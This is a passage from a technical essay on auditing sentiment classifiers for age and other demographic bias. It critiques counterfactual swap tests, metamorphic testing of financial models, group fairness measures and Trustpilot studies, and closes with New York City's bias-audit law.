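An age failure doesn't always involve older people. In the concert example, the middle-aged and teenage versions differed, and one of the paper's three sample age cases involves the same two groups. Breaking the failure rate down by pair (teenage and middle-aged, middle-aged and elderly, teenage and elderly) would show how many failures involve the elderly, and the mean score gap for each pair would show which group scores lower. Kardkovács and colleagues have published their sentences, so anyone could rerun the models and calculate both.

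The 11% also lacks a baseline. Any classifier will sometimes change its label when a neutral word changes, and the audit doesn't show how often these 14 do. Its data could supply an estimate, because each original sentence has two paraphrases with synonyms that are meant to keep both the group and the sentiment. A label that changes between them reflects the model's general instability. If that happened in 10% of cases, an 11% failure rate for age would be unremarkable. This baseline would somewhat favor the models, because a paraphrase changes more words than an age swap does.

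### When a changed score is reasonable

Counting failures makes sense only if the versions of a sentence deserve the same label, and pairs like "She looked old" and "She looked young" don't. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in classifiers of toxic comments. Their original classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic but "Some people are straight" only 2%, which is clearly a failure. But "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so it should score higher. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and argue that fairness tests should leave them out.

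Age produces many asymmetric pairs. The three sample age cases in the BTC-SAM paper, each of which more than one model failed, all have the problem:

- A couple sit on their porch with tea and classic music, "a scene reminiscent of a bygone era". With an elderly couple the scene is nostalgic. With a teenage couple it is a curiosity, or perhaps a joke.
- "Despite his age", a teenager keeps to the rituals he has followed all his life. The phrase means that he is surprisingly young for this. In the other version he is middle-aged, and it is no longer clear why his age should be an obstacle.
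- On a tour of Europe, an elderly man finds "a new lease on life". The expression implies that he had been tired or low before the trip, which is easy to imagine of an old man and stranger in a teenager.

The swaps also introduce bad grammar on only one side of the comparison. The printed sentences contain "teenager couple" and "teenager man", while the elderly versions read normally, so a classifier may be reacting to the grammar.

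The models may still have been wrong to change their output, since someone could reasonably call both porch scenes mildly positive. But a change from positive to neutral in such a pair is weak evidence of prejudice, and the paper doesn't show how many of the age cases are like this. The manual check must also have missed at least one faulty sentence, because one of the sample religion cases, about a halal deli, appears in the paper's own list of faulty sentences.

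BTC-SAM is especially likely to produce asymmetric pairs because it starts from stereotypes, and a sentence that fits the stereotype of one age group will usually be a little odd for another. Language models also change other details when asked to write about an older person. Sojib and colleagues had three models write 594 stories about everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends, with an older adult, a younger adult or simply "a person" as the main character. The older characters were often widowed, looking back on the past or getting help from someone younger, and one model named 64 of its 66 older characters Arthur. Replacing "elderly" with "teenage" in text like this leaves details that don't suit a teenager, such as a dead wife, a pension or an old-fashioned name.

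By contrast, language models seem to have learned few stereotypes about middle age. When Sojib and colleagues did not specify an age, only 6% of the main characters were between 40 and 59. BTC-SAM's instructions require a stereotype for every group, so its stereotypes of middle-aged people may be little more than weaker versions of those for the young or the old.

### Age swaps that are safer

The safest sentences get their sentiment from something that has nothing to do with age. These invented examples show the difference:

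| Sentence | Swap | Same meaning apart from age? |
|---|---|---|
| The ___ customer thanked the driver warmly. | 45-year-old / 70-year-old | Yes |
| The ___ man next door was rude to me. | 45-year-old / 70-year-old | Yes |
| The ___ woman is learning to drive. | 20-year-old / 70-year-old | No: ordinary at 20, notable at 70 |
| Despite his age, the ___ man finished the race. | 20-year-old / 70-year-old | No: too young in one, too old in the other |
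| The ___ man played with his grandchildren. | teenage / elderly | No: impossible for a teenager |

A teenager differs from an elderly person in schooling, work, marriage and legal rights as well as in age, so comparing two adults avoids many of the difficulties. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) groups adults into the bands 18 to 44, 45 to 64, and 65 and over. A test for bias against older workers or customers could compare the two older bands.

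Stating the age in years also avoids the overtones of "elderly", but a single wording isn't enough. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested different wordings with a language model that recommends films, and scored how much the recommendations changed between a younger and an older user. The score was 0.620 for a user in their 20s and one in their 50s, 0.524 for "a young adult" and "an older adult", and 0.469 for a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old. All the wordings showed an effect, but it was about a quarter smaller with exact ages than with decades, even though the two wordings describe nearly the same people.

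When a rewrite changes someone's age, everything else in the sentence that reveals age has to agree with the new one. Qian and colleagues collected 98,583 rewrites by crowd workers, about 15% of which changed age, and trained a model on them to do the same. One passage was about a child who would soon turn eleven and could rival "most boys my age". The human writer changed the age to eighteen but kept the word "boys". The trained model changed the age to twenty and "boys" to "men", which fits the new age better.

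It also matters which version of a sentence comes first. Díaz and colleagues started only from sentences about "old" people, so all the awkward wording was in the "young" versions. BTC-SAM generates sentences for each age group in turn, so the awkward wording is spread across the groups. This helps when auditors calculate a mean score gap, because some of the distortion will cancel out, but it doesn't help with a failure rate, where every distortion counts.

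People then need to check the pairs before any model scores them. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) did this for comments that mentioned a religion or a sexual or gender minority, though not for age. The researchers used a language model and a word list to rewrite comments without the mention. Three of them then judged whether each rewrite was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same label and stayed close to the original meaning. For comments about Islam, 62% of the language model's rewrites passed, against 84.5% of those made with the word list. The language model did worse on the other topics. The researchers measured score changes only on pairs that passed, because a poor rewrite can make the change look too large or too small.

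For age, the most important judgement is about labels. An auditor could show each pair to several people, some of them older, and ask whether the two sentences express the same attitude. Pairs they disagree on should be counted separately. The BTC-SAM researchers made a single judgement of valid or invalid, which doesn't distinguish a badly written sentence from one whose meaning has changed.

Failures may be much rarer with ordinary text. Qian and colleagues used their rewriting model to change gender, race or age in SST-2 film reviews that mention people, then counted how often a fine-tuned classifier changed its label. Across eight classifiers, the label changed in 0.5% to 3.1% of reviews. These percentages are consistent with a set of 196 reviews, which would mean one to six changed labels per classifier. The two SST-2 models in the BTC-SAM audit failed 6.0% and 9.6% of the age cases.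 The comparison is loose because the BTC-SAM models had three versions of each sentence to fail on and could fail on a difference in scores even if the label stayed the same. Qian and colleagues also don't report age separately. Still, the comparison suggests that sentences written to provoke bias give a poor estimate of how often it affects everyday reviews.

Safe pairs cannot test how a classifier handles comments like "still driving at 82 and sharp as a tack", because changing the age to 32 changes the meaning. Customers do write such comments, and a classifier may misread them. An auditor would have to collect them, have people label them, and count how often the model gets them wrong.

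## Financial sentiment models tested on altered news sentences

Auditors can start from text written for other purposes instead of writing test sentences to provoke bias. They find a sentence that mentions a person, change the identity term and check whether the model's label stays the same.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and they use it when nobody knows the correct output in advance. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala, 2025) illustrates it with a program that computes cosines. A tester who doesn't know the cosine of 1.3 can still check that the program gives the same answer for 1.3 and 2π − 1.3, since their cosines are equal.

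### Finding the person in a real review

BiasFinder, which Asyrofi and colleagues built in 2021, automates the swap for film reviews and tweets. To test for gender bias, it uses standard language tools to group words that refer to the same person, such as "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her". These tools make mistakes, so BiasFinder keeps a text only if exactly one group refers to a person. It replaces the words in that group with blanks and fills them with, for example, 30 common male and 30 common female names.

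Asyrofi and colleagues found that their BERT classifier for film reviews gave different labels to 7,723 gender pairs and 200,400 occupation pairs. As a share of all possible pairs, both failure rates are between 0.2% and 0.5%. The occupation count is 26 times as high largely because more occupation pairs were possible. A text with a blank for a name yields at most 30 × 30 = 900 pairs of a man and a woman, while one with a blank for an occupation takes 79 jobs and yields 79 × 78 / 2 = 3,081 pairs. There were also nearly five times as many occupation texts.

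The occupation swaps also read badly. Two native speakers rated samples from 1 (not fluent) to 3 (fluent), and the average was 3 for names from different countries, 2.61 for gender and 1.77 for occupation. The midpoint of that scale is 2, but Asyrofi and colleagues take it to be 1.5 and so call 1.77 passable. In one text, the "driver of the tour car" became its "secretary". A new job often doesn't fit the rest of the sentence, though a new name usually does, and age is more like a job in this respect.

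### Changing two attributes at once

A model might treat Black women differently from both Black men and white women, and a test that changes one attribute at a time could miss this. *HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that also changes two attributes together. The program uses lists of words for race, gender and "body" (appearance and disability), drawn from annotated social media posts. If a text contains a word from each of two lists, the program makes three altered versions by changing each word separately and both together.

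HINTER then compares the grammatical structure of each altered text with the original's and discards the altered text if the two differ too much. This check removed 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts. Souani and colleagues count the label changes in discarded texts as false alarms, although failing a grammar check doesn't prove that a label change is harmless. The check also misses changes of meaning. In one text that passed, a review's description of a cartoon changed from "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly".

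A failure is "hidden" if the label stays the same when either of two attributes is changed alone but flips when both are changed. In one film review, GPT-3.5's label stayed negative when "British" moviegoers became "Pakistani" or when "people" became "trans women", but became positive when both changed. Across the film reviews, GPT-3.5 changed its label in 7.1% of the two-attribute tests and Llama 2 in 3.5%. About 28% of these failures were hidden. The study prompted both models and used fine-tuned classifiers only on legal texts.

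A hidden failure can occur even if the model has no special bias against the combination of gender and race. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.56 for the original sentence and the cut-off is 0.5. Changing the gender alone lowers it by 0.03, to 0.53, and changing the race alone lowers it by 0.04, to 0.52. If the two effects add up, changing both gives 0.49 and the label flips. To test whether the model reacts to the combination itself, an auditor would have to compare the shift from the double change with the sum of the two separate shifts.

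### Five financial models

In finance, "bias" usually means something other than unequal treatment of people. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers and identified five recurring biases, none of which concerns social groups. One example is look-ahead bias, where a test uses information that was not available at the time.

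In *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) tested five models already fine-tuned on financial text for demographic bias. Three were small classifiers with 44 to 110 million weights, and two, FinMA and FinGPT, were text-generating models with 7 billion weights each. The researchers ran HINTER on 16,969 sentences of US financial news, which produced 125,161 pairs of an original and an altered sentence.

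The researchers asked the generative models whether each statement was negative, positive or neutral. They allowed only answers that began with one of these labels and turned the scores for the three labels into probabilities, so that the output could be compared with that of the classifiers. The figures below are flip rates, except in the last column, which gives the share of two-attribute failures that were hidden.

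| Model | Body changed | Gender changed | Race changed | One attribute, average | Two attributes, average | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinGPT | 5.39% | 6.10% | 6.13% | 6.05% | 5.97% | 31.3% |
| FinMA | 9.23% | 2.77% | 3.25% | 3.99% | 3.23% | 4.1% |
| FinBERT | 1.89% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.58% | 0.75% | 30.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 30.0% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 1.69% | 0.70% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 30.0% |

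The small classifiers changed their predictions far less often than the large models did. Changing two attributes instead of one made little difference to these rates, though it slightly lowered them for FinMA and FinGPT. Hidden failures were a large share of the two-attribute failures, but only about 0.2% of all two-attribute pairs for the small classifiers and 1.9% for FinGPT.

FinMA's 3.99% average may be a mistake. Weighting its three single-attribute rates by the published number of pairs for each attribute gives 3.6%, while the same calculation reproduces the other models' averages to within 0.01 points. The published pair counts add up to 250,424, about twice the stated total of 125,161, which suggests that almost all the pairs are two-attribute pairs, each counted under both of its attributes. The paper doesn't give the number of distinct single-attribute pairs.

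Hadj Kacem and colleagues suggest using small classifiers instead of large models to reduce bias. Their evidence isn't enough to support this, because they measured flips but not accuracy, and a model that labelled every sentence neutral would never flip. The labels supplied with the news sentences couldn't have provided a reliable measure of accuracy, because Liang, Li and Chen (2024), who collected the sentences for *Enhancing Financial Market Predictions*, labelled them with FinBERT, one of the five models in the audit. In their sample, a report that Apple had risen to a 35-week high is labelled negative.

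FinGPT's failures may also have little to do with social groups. Its flip rate is between 5.4% and 6.1% no matter which single attribute changes, which would be expected if it often changed its label after any small edit. Like the BTC-SAM audit, this audit has no baseline, such as the flip rate when "Tuesday" becomes "Thursday".

### Two identical rows

DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa have the same figures in every column. The paper's text also reports a "full overlap" between the pairs that the two models failed, so the match is not a printing error in the table. The paper does not explain the overlap, which would cover about 940 two-attribute pairs (0.75% of 125,161).

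The two models differ in architecture and size, so it would be very surprising for them to fail on exactly the same pairs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that even retrained copies of one model can differ in bias. It seems more likely that the researchers loaded one model twice or copied one set of results over the other. Both models are public and Hadj Kacem and colleagues have released their code, so someone could check by running both models on a few hundred of the pairs.

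One of the paper's main findings is that the three small classifiers share over 94% of their failures, and that testers can therefore reuse failing pairs from one on another. If two of the three sets of results come from the same model, this finding depends on a comparison between FinBERT and only one other classifier.

The large models show no such agreement. The paper reports only nine pairs that both FinMA and FinGPT fail on. If their failures were unrelated, about 240 two-attribute pairs would fail in both by chance (125,161 × 3.23% × 5.97%). Sentences that one large model fails on may therefore be useless for testing another.

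### Ranking pairs with a small model

When a model fails only a few pairs in a hundred, most of the computing time goes to pairs that pass. Hadj Kacem and colleagues tried to save time by running a small model on all the pairs first, ranking them by how far the small model's probabilities shifted, and testing the large model on the highest-ranked pairs.

They measured the shift with the **Jensen–Shannon distance**, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and at most 1. Let p be the probabilities for the original sentence, q those for the altered one, and m the average of the two. Then

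distance = √( ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ) )

where k runs over the labels. Here are two invented pairs, with probabilities in the order positive, neutral, negative:

| Pair | Original | Altered | Distance | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30 | no |
| B | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.05 | yes |

For pair A, m is (0.75, 0.19, 0.06). The two sums are 0.105 and 0.078, their average is 0.092, and the square root of that is 0.30. Pair A ranks well above pair B, even though only pair B's label flips in the small model. The ranking assumes that a swap that greatly changes a small model's output will also affect a large model's output.

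When the researchers ranked the sentence pairs with DistilRoBERTa, the top 20% contained 73% of FinMA's failures and the top 40% contained 90%, while random selection would be expected to find 20% and 40%. Starting with the pairs that changed DistilRoBERTa's own label helped much less, because few of those pairs also changed FinMA's label.

The top 40% of the list contained nearly 6 percentage points fewer of FinGPT's failures than a random 40% would have. An auditor can't know beforehand whether a new model will behave like FinMA or like FinGPT.

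Testing only the top-ranked pairs also overstates the flip rate. Suppose a model fails 400 of 10,000 pairs, or 4%. If the top 2,000 contain 73% of the failures, or 292, the flip rate among them is 14.6%, compared with about 1.4% among the other 8,000. To get both examples of failures and an unbiased estimate of the flip rate, an auditor could test the top-ranked pairs together with a random sample. The sample would also show whether the ranking works for that model.

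Testers can also rank kinds of alteration without a small model. In *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, Giramata and Kanewala (2025) ranked them by how varied the resulting sentences were, which improved the rate of finding faults by 22% over random order. Neither method reduces the computation needed to make the test sentences. HINTER's grammar check took the most computing time in Souani and colleagues' experiments.

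### Swaps that change the news

Some of the altered sentences should not have the same label as the original. The word list treats "CEO" and "Assistant" as a gender swap because people associate the first job with men and the second with women. But a CEO's sudden resignation may be bad news for shareholders, while an assistant's rarely is, so a model would be correct to change its label.

The body list allows "man" to become "autistic man", which adds a detail about the person instead of replacing one group with another. Four of the five models had their highest single-attribute flip rate on body words, and the added words may explain part of that rate.

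The race list includes nationalities, which in financial news often describe companies or economies. One of the paper's examples changes "He leads the American firm to success" to "She leads the Asian firm to success". Because "American" describes the firm, the altered sentence is about a different company. This problem could affect many pairs, since the published counts imply that about 97% of them include a change of race or nationality. The examples Liang and colleagues print from their collection are about share prices, earnings and the unemployment rate, and hardly mention individuals.

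HINTER looks only for words on its lists, whereas BiasFinder's gender and country tests require the text to refer to a person. Hadj Kacem and colleagues' flip rates combine pairs about people with pairs about companies and countries, and they don't report how many pairs describe a person.

### What an age version would need

The audit did not alter any age words, so it does not show how these models treat older people. A low flip rate for other attributes does not rule out age bias. FinBERT changed its label in under 1% of these pairs, but apparently the same classifier failed 7.8% of the age cases that Kardkovács and colleagues used. Their test applied a stricter rule and used very different sentences.

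An age version of the test would need news about individuals, such as reports of appointments, retirements or complaints against banks. It would also need a new word list, as Souani and colleagues acknowledge for any attribute outside their three. Simple word matching would work badly because financial text often uses age-related words for things other than people, such as a 30-year mortgage, a 150-year-old bank or a young company. The program would have to confirm that the age describes a person, as BiasFinder does for gender.

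Few news sentences give someone's age, but a tester could add one. Reddy and colleagues add identity terms to prompts that had none, for example turning "this individual" into "this young individual". Similarly, "the chief executive said" could become "the 45-year-old chief executive said" and "the 68-year-old chief executive said". The tester should compare these two versions with each other, not with the original, which mentions no age.

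Someone would still have to read the sentence pairs, because a person's age can matter to investors. If a company has no successor lined up, investors have more reason to worry about a chief executive of 74 than one of 50. Sentences in which the person only comments on quarterly sales would be safer to use.

A tester would need four versions of each sentence to test age and gender together: a younger man, an older man, a younger woman and an older woman. One of Reddy and colleagues' examples changes age and ethnicity at once, from "a young Asian employee" to "an old Hispanic employee". If the output changed, a tester couldn't tell from that pair alone whether age, ethnicity or the combination was responsible.

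The number of pairs also matters, because at a flip rate of 0.6%, a thousand age pairs would produce only about six failures. Recording probabilities as well as labels would provide more information from each pair.

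## Audits that compare real groups of people, and the missing age label

To test whether a sentiment model misclassifies what older people write, an auditor needs labelled texts by writers of known age. Changing "young" to "old" in a sentence can't test this. Younger and older people write different texts, so the auditor has no matched pairs and has to compare rates for whole groups.

### Four group measures

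Suppose an auditor has 100 reviews by writers under 60 and 100 by writers aged 60 or over, and knows which reviews are really positive. Four measures are in common use:

- The **accuracy gap** is the share of correct labels for younger writers minus the share for older ones.
- The **statistical parity difference** is the share of younger writers' texts that the classifier labels positive minus the share for older writers, whatever the correct labels are.
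- The **equal opportunity difference** counts only texts that really are positive. It is the share of these that the classifier labels positive for younger writers minus the share for older ones.
- The **impact ratio** is the share of positive labels in one group divided by the share in the group that gets the most.

In this invented example, two classifiers treat the younger writers identically but differ on the older ones:

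| | Under 60, A and B | 60 and over, A | 60 and over, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really positive reviews | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Positive reviews labelled positive | 54 | 36 | 36 |
| Negative reviews labelled positive | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| All reviews labelled positive | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Correct labels | 88 | 87 | 72 |
| **Accuracy gap** | | 1 point | 16 points |
| **Statistical parity difference** | | 15 points | 0 |
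| **Equal opportunity difference** | | 0 | 0 |
| **Impact ratio** | | 0.75 | 1.00 |

In both groups, Classifier A misses 10% of positive reviews and mislabels 15% of negative ones. Its statistical parity difference is large only because the older writers had more complaints. Classifier B does perfectly on three of the four measures, yet it labels 24 of the older writers' 60 complaints positive. The equal opportunity difference doesn't detect this because it leaves out negative reviews.

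The accuracy gap can miss a problem too. If a third classifier recognised 30 of the older writers' 40 positive reviews and mislabelled two of their complaints, it would get 88 labels right, the same as for younger writers. But it would recognise 90% of younger writers' praise and 75% of older writers', an equal opportunity difference of 15 points.

For a shop that wants to know what its customers think, errors matter most, so classifier A is clearly better. If a positive label gets someone a job interview, the difference in positive labels matters as well, and an auditor would want to know why older applicants get fewer.

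### A test on inserted names

Zuiran's (2025) master's thesis, *Cross-Dataset Fairness Evaluation of Transformer-Based Sentiment Models*, applies these measures to RoBERTa and MentalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to mental-health text, both fine-tuned on the SST-2 film reviews. Using measures that included the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference and both kinds of error rate, Zuiran found differences by gender and ethnicity but did not test age.

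The "non-binary and Asian users" that Zuiran refers to are gender-neutral and Asian names inserted into test sentences, regardless of who wrote the sentences. Gupta, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2023) built the test set, CALM, by taking sentences from existing datasets and replacing the people in them with a blank. They filled each blank with 50 names for each of seven groups: male, female, gender-neutral, Caucasian, African American, Hispanic and Asian. The 77 sentiment templates therefore give 77 × 350 = 26,950 test texts.

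The thesis is thus closer to the template tests of Kiritchenko and Mohammad than to a comparison of real writers. This makes the statistical parity difference easier to interpret, because every sentence appears with names from every group. The true share of positive texts is therefore the same for each group, and any difference in labels must come from the names.

Some test sentences may also be altered versions of phrases the models trained on, because one of CALM's four sources for sentiment templates is SST, the collection behind SST-2. This overlap might hide differences that would appear in new text.

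Averaging over templates can hide differences between groups in CALM. When Gupta and colleagues tested 20 general language models, accuracy on a single template often varied considerably between groups, but the groups' averages over all templates were within about three percentage points of each other. Their bias score keeps these differences from cancelling out by taking the gap between the best and worst group within each template before averaging.

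### Reviews by men and women

Thelwall's studies of hotel and restaurant reviews are an earlier example of how to compare real writers. They use the reviewer's star rating as the correct label, so nobody has to guess what the reviewer felt. For *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), he trained classifiers on three sets of reviews with equal numbers of each rating. Balancing the ratings matters because five-star reviews may be easier to classify than three-star ones, which would make a group that gives more five-star reviews seem easier to classify.

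Accuracy was higher on women's reviews in all three sets. Adding more reviews from both genders helped more than training a separate model for each. In *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), a word-list method also did worse on men's TripAdvisor reviews, which Thelwall attributes to men expressing sentiment less explicitly.

A much larger comparison supports the direction of this result. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, used 1.7 million posts by 146,883 people on TalkLife, a site where users share how they feel. Users tag each of their posts with a mood, so the study didn't rely on an outsider's reading. The researchers counted two kinds of classifier error: labeling a negative mood positive or the reverse, and labeling either one neutral.

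Fine-tuned classifiers, word lists and prompted language models all made more errors on men's posts. The team compared how often positive posts were mistaken for negative ones, or the reverse, in 144 combinations of a model and a mood. This comparison excluded the language models, which were not in the registered plan. Men's error rate was significantly higher in 115 combinations, and women's was not significantly higher in any. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat posts as independent although the average user wrote about 12. Even so, the consistency of the results is hard to dismiss.

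Human annotators make the same mistake. In a separate dataset of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, they guessed the writer's emotion wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. If annotators also misread older writers, a benchmark built on their labels will count a model's matching errors as correct. An age audit therefore needs each writer's age and the writer's own rating or mood.

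Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how much such errors could distort a comparison between groups. If a classifier misses a share e of women's emotional posts and e + Δ of men's, women will appear to express the emotion more often by

(1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

even if both express it equally. With e = 0.30 and Δ = 0.05, this is 0.70 / 0.65 − 1, or 7.7%. The result was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood. These figures compare a group of only women with a group of only men, and real samples differ less. With the same error rates, a sample that is 60% women would show only about 1.5% more emotion than one that is 40% women.

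The same arithmetic applies to age. If a classifier misses older customers' praise more often than younger customers' praise, a shop's measured satisfaction will fall as its customer base ages, even if customers are as satisfied as before.

### Three comparisons of younger and older reviewers

Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, is a rare source of reviews with both star ratings and self-reported ages. At least three teams have published results by age for pre-trained models fine-tuned on its reviews. The teams were developing methods for privacy or fairness, not auditing age bias, and they reported results for ordinary fine-tuned models as a baseline.

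Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, fine-tuned BERT on about 22,000 US reviews. The model correctly classified 84.63% of test reviews by people under 34 and 84.65% of those by people over 45. The gender gap was larger, with accuracy 1.57 points higher for men, which is the opposite of what Thelwall found and of what Smirnov and colleagues found.

The accuracy gap of 0.02 points is not strong evidence of equal treatment, because with 2,767 test reviews the uncertainty in the age gap is roughly three points either way. The ratings were also very uneven, and Lyu and colleagues did not balance them as Thelwall had. A program that always gave the most common label would have been right 79.4% of the time, so most of BERT's accuracy is weak evidence of how well it classifies reviews from either age group.

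Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022) balanced the groups in *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation*. They fine-tuned the last layers of DistilBERT on about 18,500 UK reviews from each of four groups: younger men, older men, younger women and older women. The model's F1 score was 0.933, and the best and worst groups differed by only 0.018.

Each group in this test had at most 200 reviews, which is too few to find a moderate gap. At that size, chance alone can easily separate two groups by five points. Hansen and colleagues averaged three training runs, but more runs don't make up for having few reviews. The published gap is between the best and worst of the four groups, so it could reflect gender, age or both.

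Aguirre and Dredze had the most data, 100,000 reviews with three sentiment labels, and they set aside a fifth for testing. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa model had these F1 scores, on a scale of 100:

| | Under 35 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| **Men** | 83.1 | 84.6 |

The model did 3.2 points worse on older women than on younger women, but 1.5 points better on older men than on younger men. Averaging men and women partly cancels out these differences, giving 85.1 for the younger writers and 84.3 for the older ones, so an audit of age alone would have missed most of this.

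The gap for women may not be a stable property of the data, though. When Aguirre and Dredze trained a model on the same reviews with a method that discourages shortcuts, it scored 82.7 for younger women and 85.7 for older ones. The paper gives one score per group with no margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the method and how much would have come from any retraining.

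Aguirre and Dredze also used a stricter measure based on **equalised odds**, which requires a classifier to make each kind of error at the same rate in every group. For each combination of true and predicted label, they took the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates. They reported the logarithm of the largest ratio, which was 0.95 for the ordinary model, equivalent to a ratio of about 2.6 (e^0.95). The model might, for example, have labelled 2.6% of one group's complaints positive and 1% of another's. That difference would hardly affect F1, but it would matter to a company that follows up every complaint.

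The three studies show no large, consistent penalty for older reviewers, but they do not rule out a gap of a few points. They also share a source, so they are not independent evidence about other kinds of writing. Many reviewers over 45 are probably in their late forties and fifties, and none of the studies gives a separate result for people over 65.

### Why so few datasets can be used

Most text collected from the web comes without the writer's age. It is unclear how often text datasets record it, but in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) examined the documentation of 92 face datasets and found that only 24 gave any information about age. Five had a stated age range that included people over 65, and one included people over 85.

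Even when datasets recorded age, their categories were hard to compare. One had a top category of "31 and above", and another used only "young" and "old" without defining them. About a quarter of the 24 datasets drew their subjects from university students. Park and colleagues suggest recording exact ages or using the categories of a national census. Either would also help with text, because auditors could then compare people in their fifties with people in their eighties.

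Older writers are also scarce in text that is labeled with the writer's age. Hansen and colleagues trained a topic classifier on 44,702 blog posts, of which only 4,730 (10.6%) were by people over 35.

An auditor could try to infer the missing ages. In *Neural User Factor Adaptation for Text Classification*, Huang and Paul (2019) used face-recognition software on profile photos to sort Twitter, Amazon and Yelp users into those aged 30 or under and those over 30. Human annotators then looked at the photos of 100 users. The software's age labels matched theirs 68% of the time overall, ranging from 56% to 92% across datasets. The annotators were also guessing, and the first two disagreed with each other on 15% of photos.

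Errors like these make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on younger writers and 85% on older ones, and 68% of the people in each inferred group belong there. The measured accuracies are then

- "younger" group: 0.68 × 90 + 0.32 × 85 = 88.4%
- "older" group: 0.68 × 85 + 0.32 × 90 = 86.6%

The measured gap is 1.8 points instead of 5. The same problem affects a reassuring result in Huang and Paul's paper. They listed the 1,000 words and phrases most closely tied to the sentiment label in each age group, and the two lists shared 91% to 96% of their entries, depending on the review dataset. That suggests younger and older reviewers express opinions in much the same words, but mixing up the groups would also raise the overlap.

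Guessing age from the text itself is worse. In *TextAge*, Cheekati, Gupta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the age group of a speaker or writer from over 600,000 entries, including children's conversations and transcripts of a reality television show. The F1 score was 0.93 for children and 0.36 for people in their fifties. It was zero for people in their sixties and seventies, probably because the data included so few of them.

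Much newer models can also be misled by style. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models were asked who wrote an answer that came from a 17-year-old. Claude Fable 5 was right in 33 of 36 trials and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. Models that got it wrong mostly chose a 28-year-old, apparently because they took formal, cautious phrasing as a sign of age. The test used only one text, so it doesn't measure how well the models guess age in general, but it illustrates a problem for audits. If a program puts formal writers in the "older" group, the audit will measure how a classifier handles formal writing. Huang and Paul used photos partly to avoid this problem.

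### New York City's audit law leaves out age

Employers have more reason than most to know the ages of the people they assess, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires them to have an automated employment decision tool audited for bias before they use it. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the *AEDT FAQ* of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the law took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began that July.

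The audits must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but they don't have to cover age. They test only for unequal outcomes, so an employer can comply without finding out whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group than another.

The law covers tools that use methods such as machine learning to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, output meets this test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A sentiment classifier that ranks applicants by how positive their written answers sound could be covered. So could a shop's average sentiment score for customer comments, if the shop uses it as the main basis for deciding whom to promote. The law wouldn't apply if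 the shop used the score only to set bonuses.

The impact ratio compares the groups' selection rates when a tool selects people. If the tool gives scores instead, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This measure can hide a difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 applicants under 40 and 100 aged 40 or over take a scored test, and 55 of the younger applicants and 45 of the older ones score above the median. The ratio is 45 / 55 = 0.82, just above the 0.8 that US employers often use as a warning level. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are under 40, the ratio for interviews is 5 / 15 = 0.33.

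The law sets no minimum ratio, but it requires employers to have an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The New York State Comptroller reviewed how well the city had enforced these duties between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 potential breaches among 32 companies, while DCWP had found one. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

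The US federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers and applicants aged 40 or over, but it doesn't require employers to audit their tools or publish impact ratios. A tool could have good published audit results under the city's law and still disadvantage older applicants in ways that violate the federal act.

An employer that wanted to add age to its audit could start with 40 as the dividing line, but should also check narrower age groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants under 40, 50% of those aged 40 to 54 and 30% of those aged 55 or over. If four-fifths of the applicants aged 40 or over are in the middle group, the selection rate for everyone aged 40 or over is 46%. The impact ratio is then 0.92, which hides the ratio of 0.60 for applicants aged 55 or over.

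## Fine-tuning a model to reduce its bias

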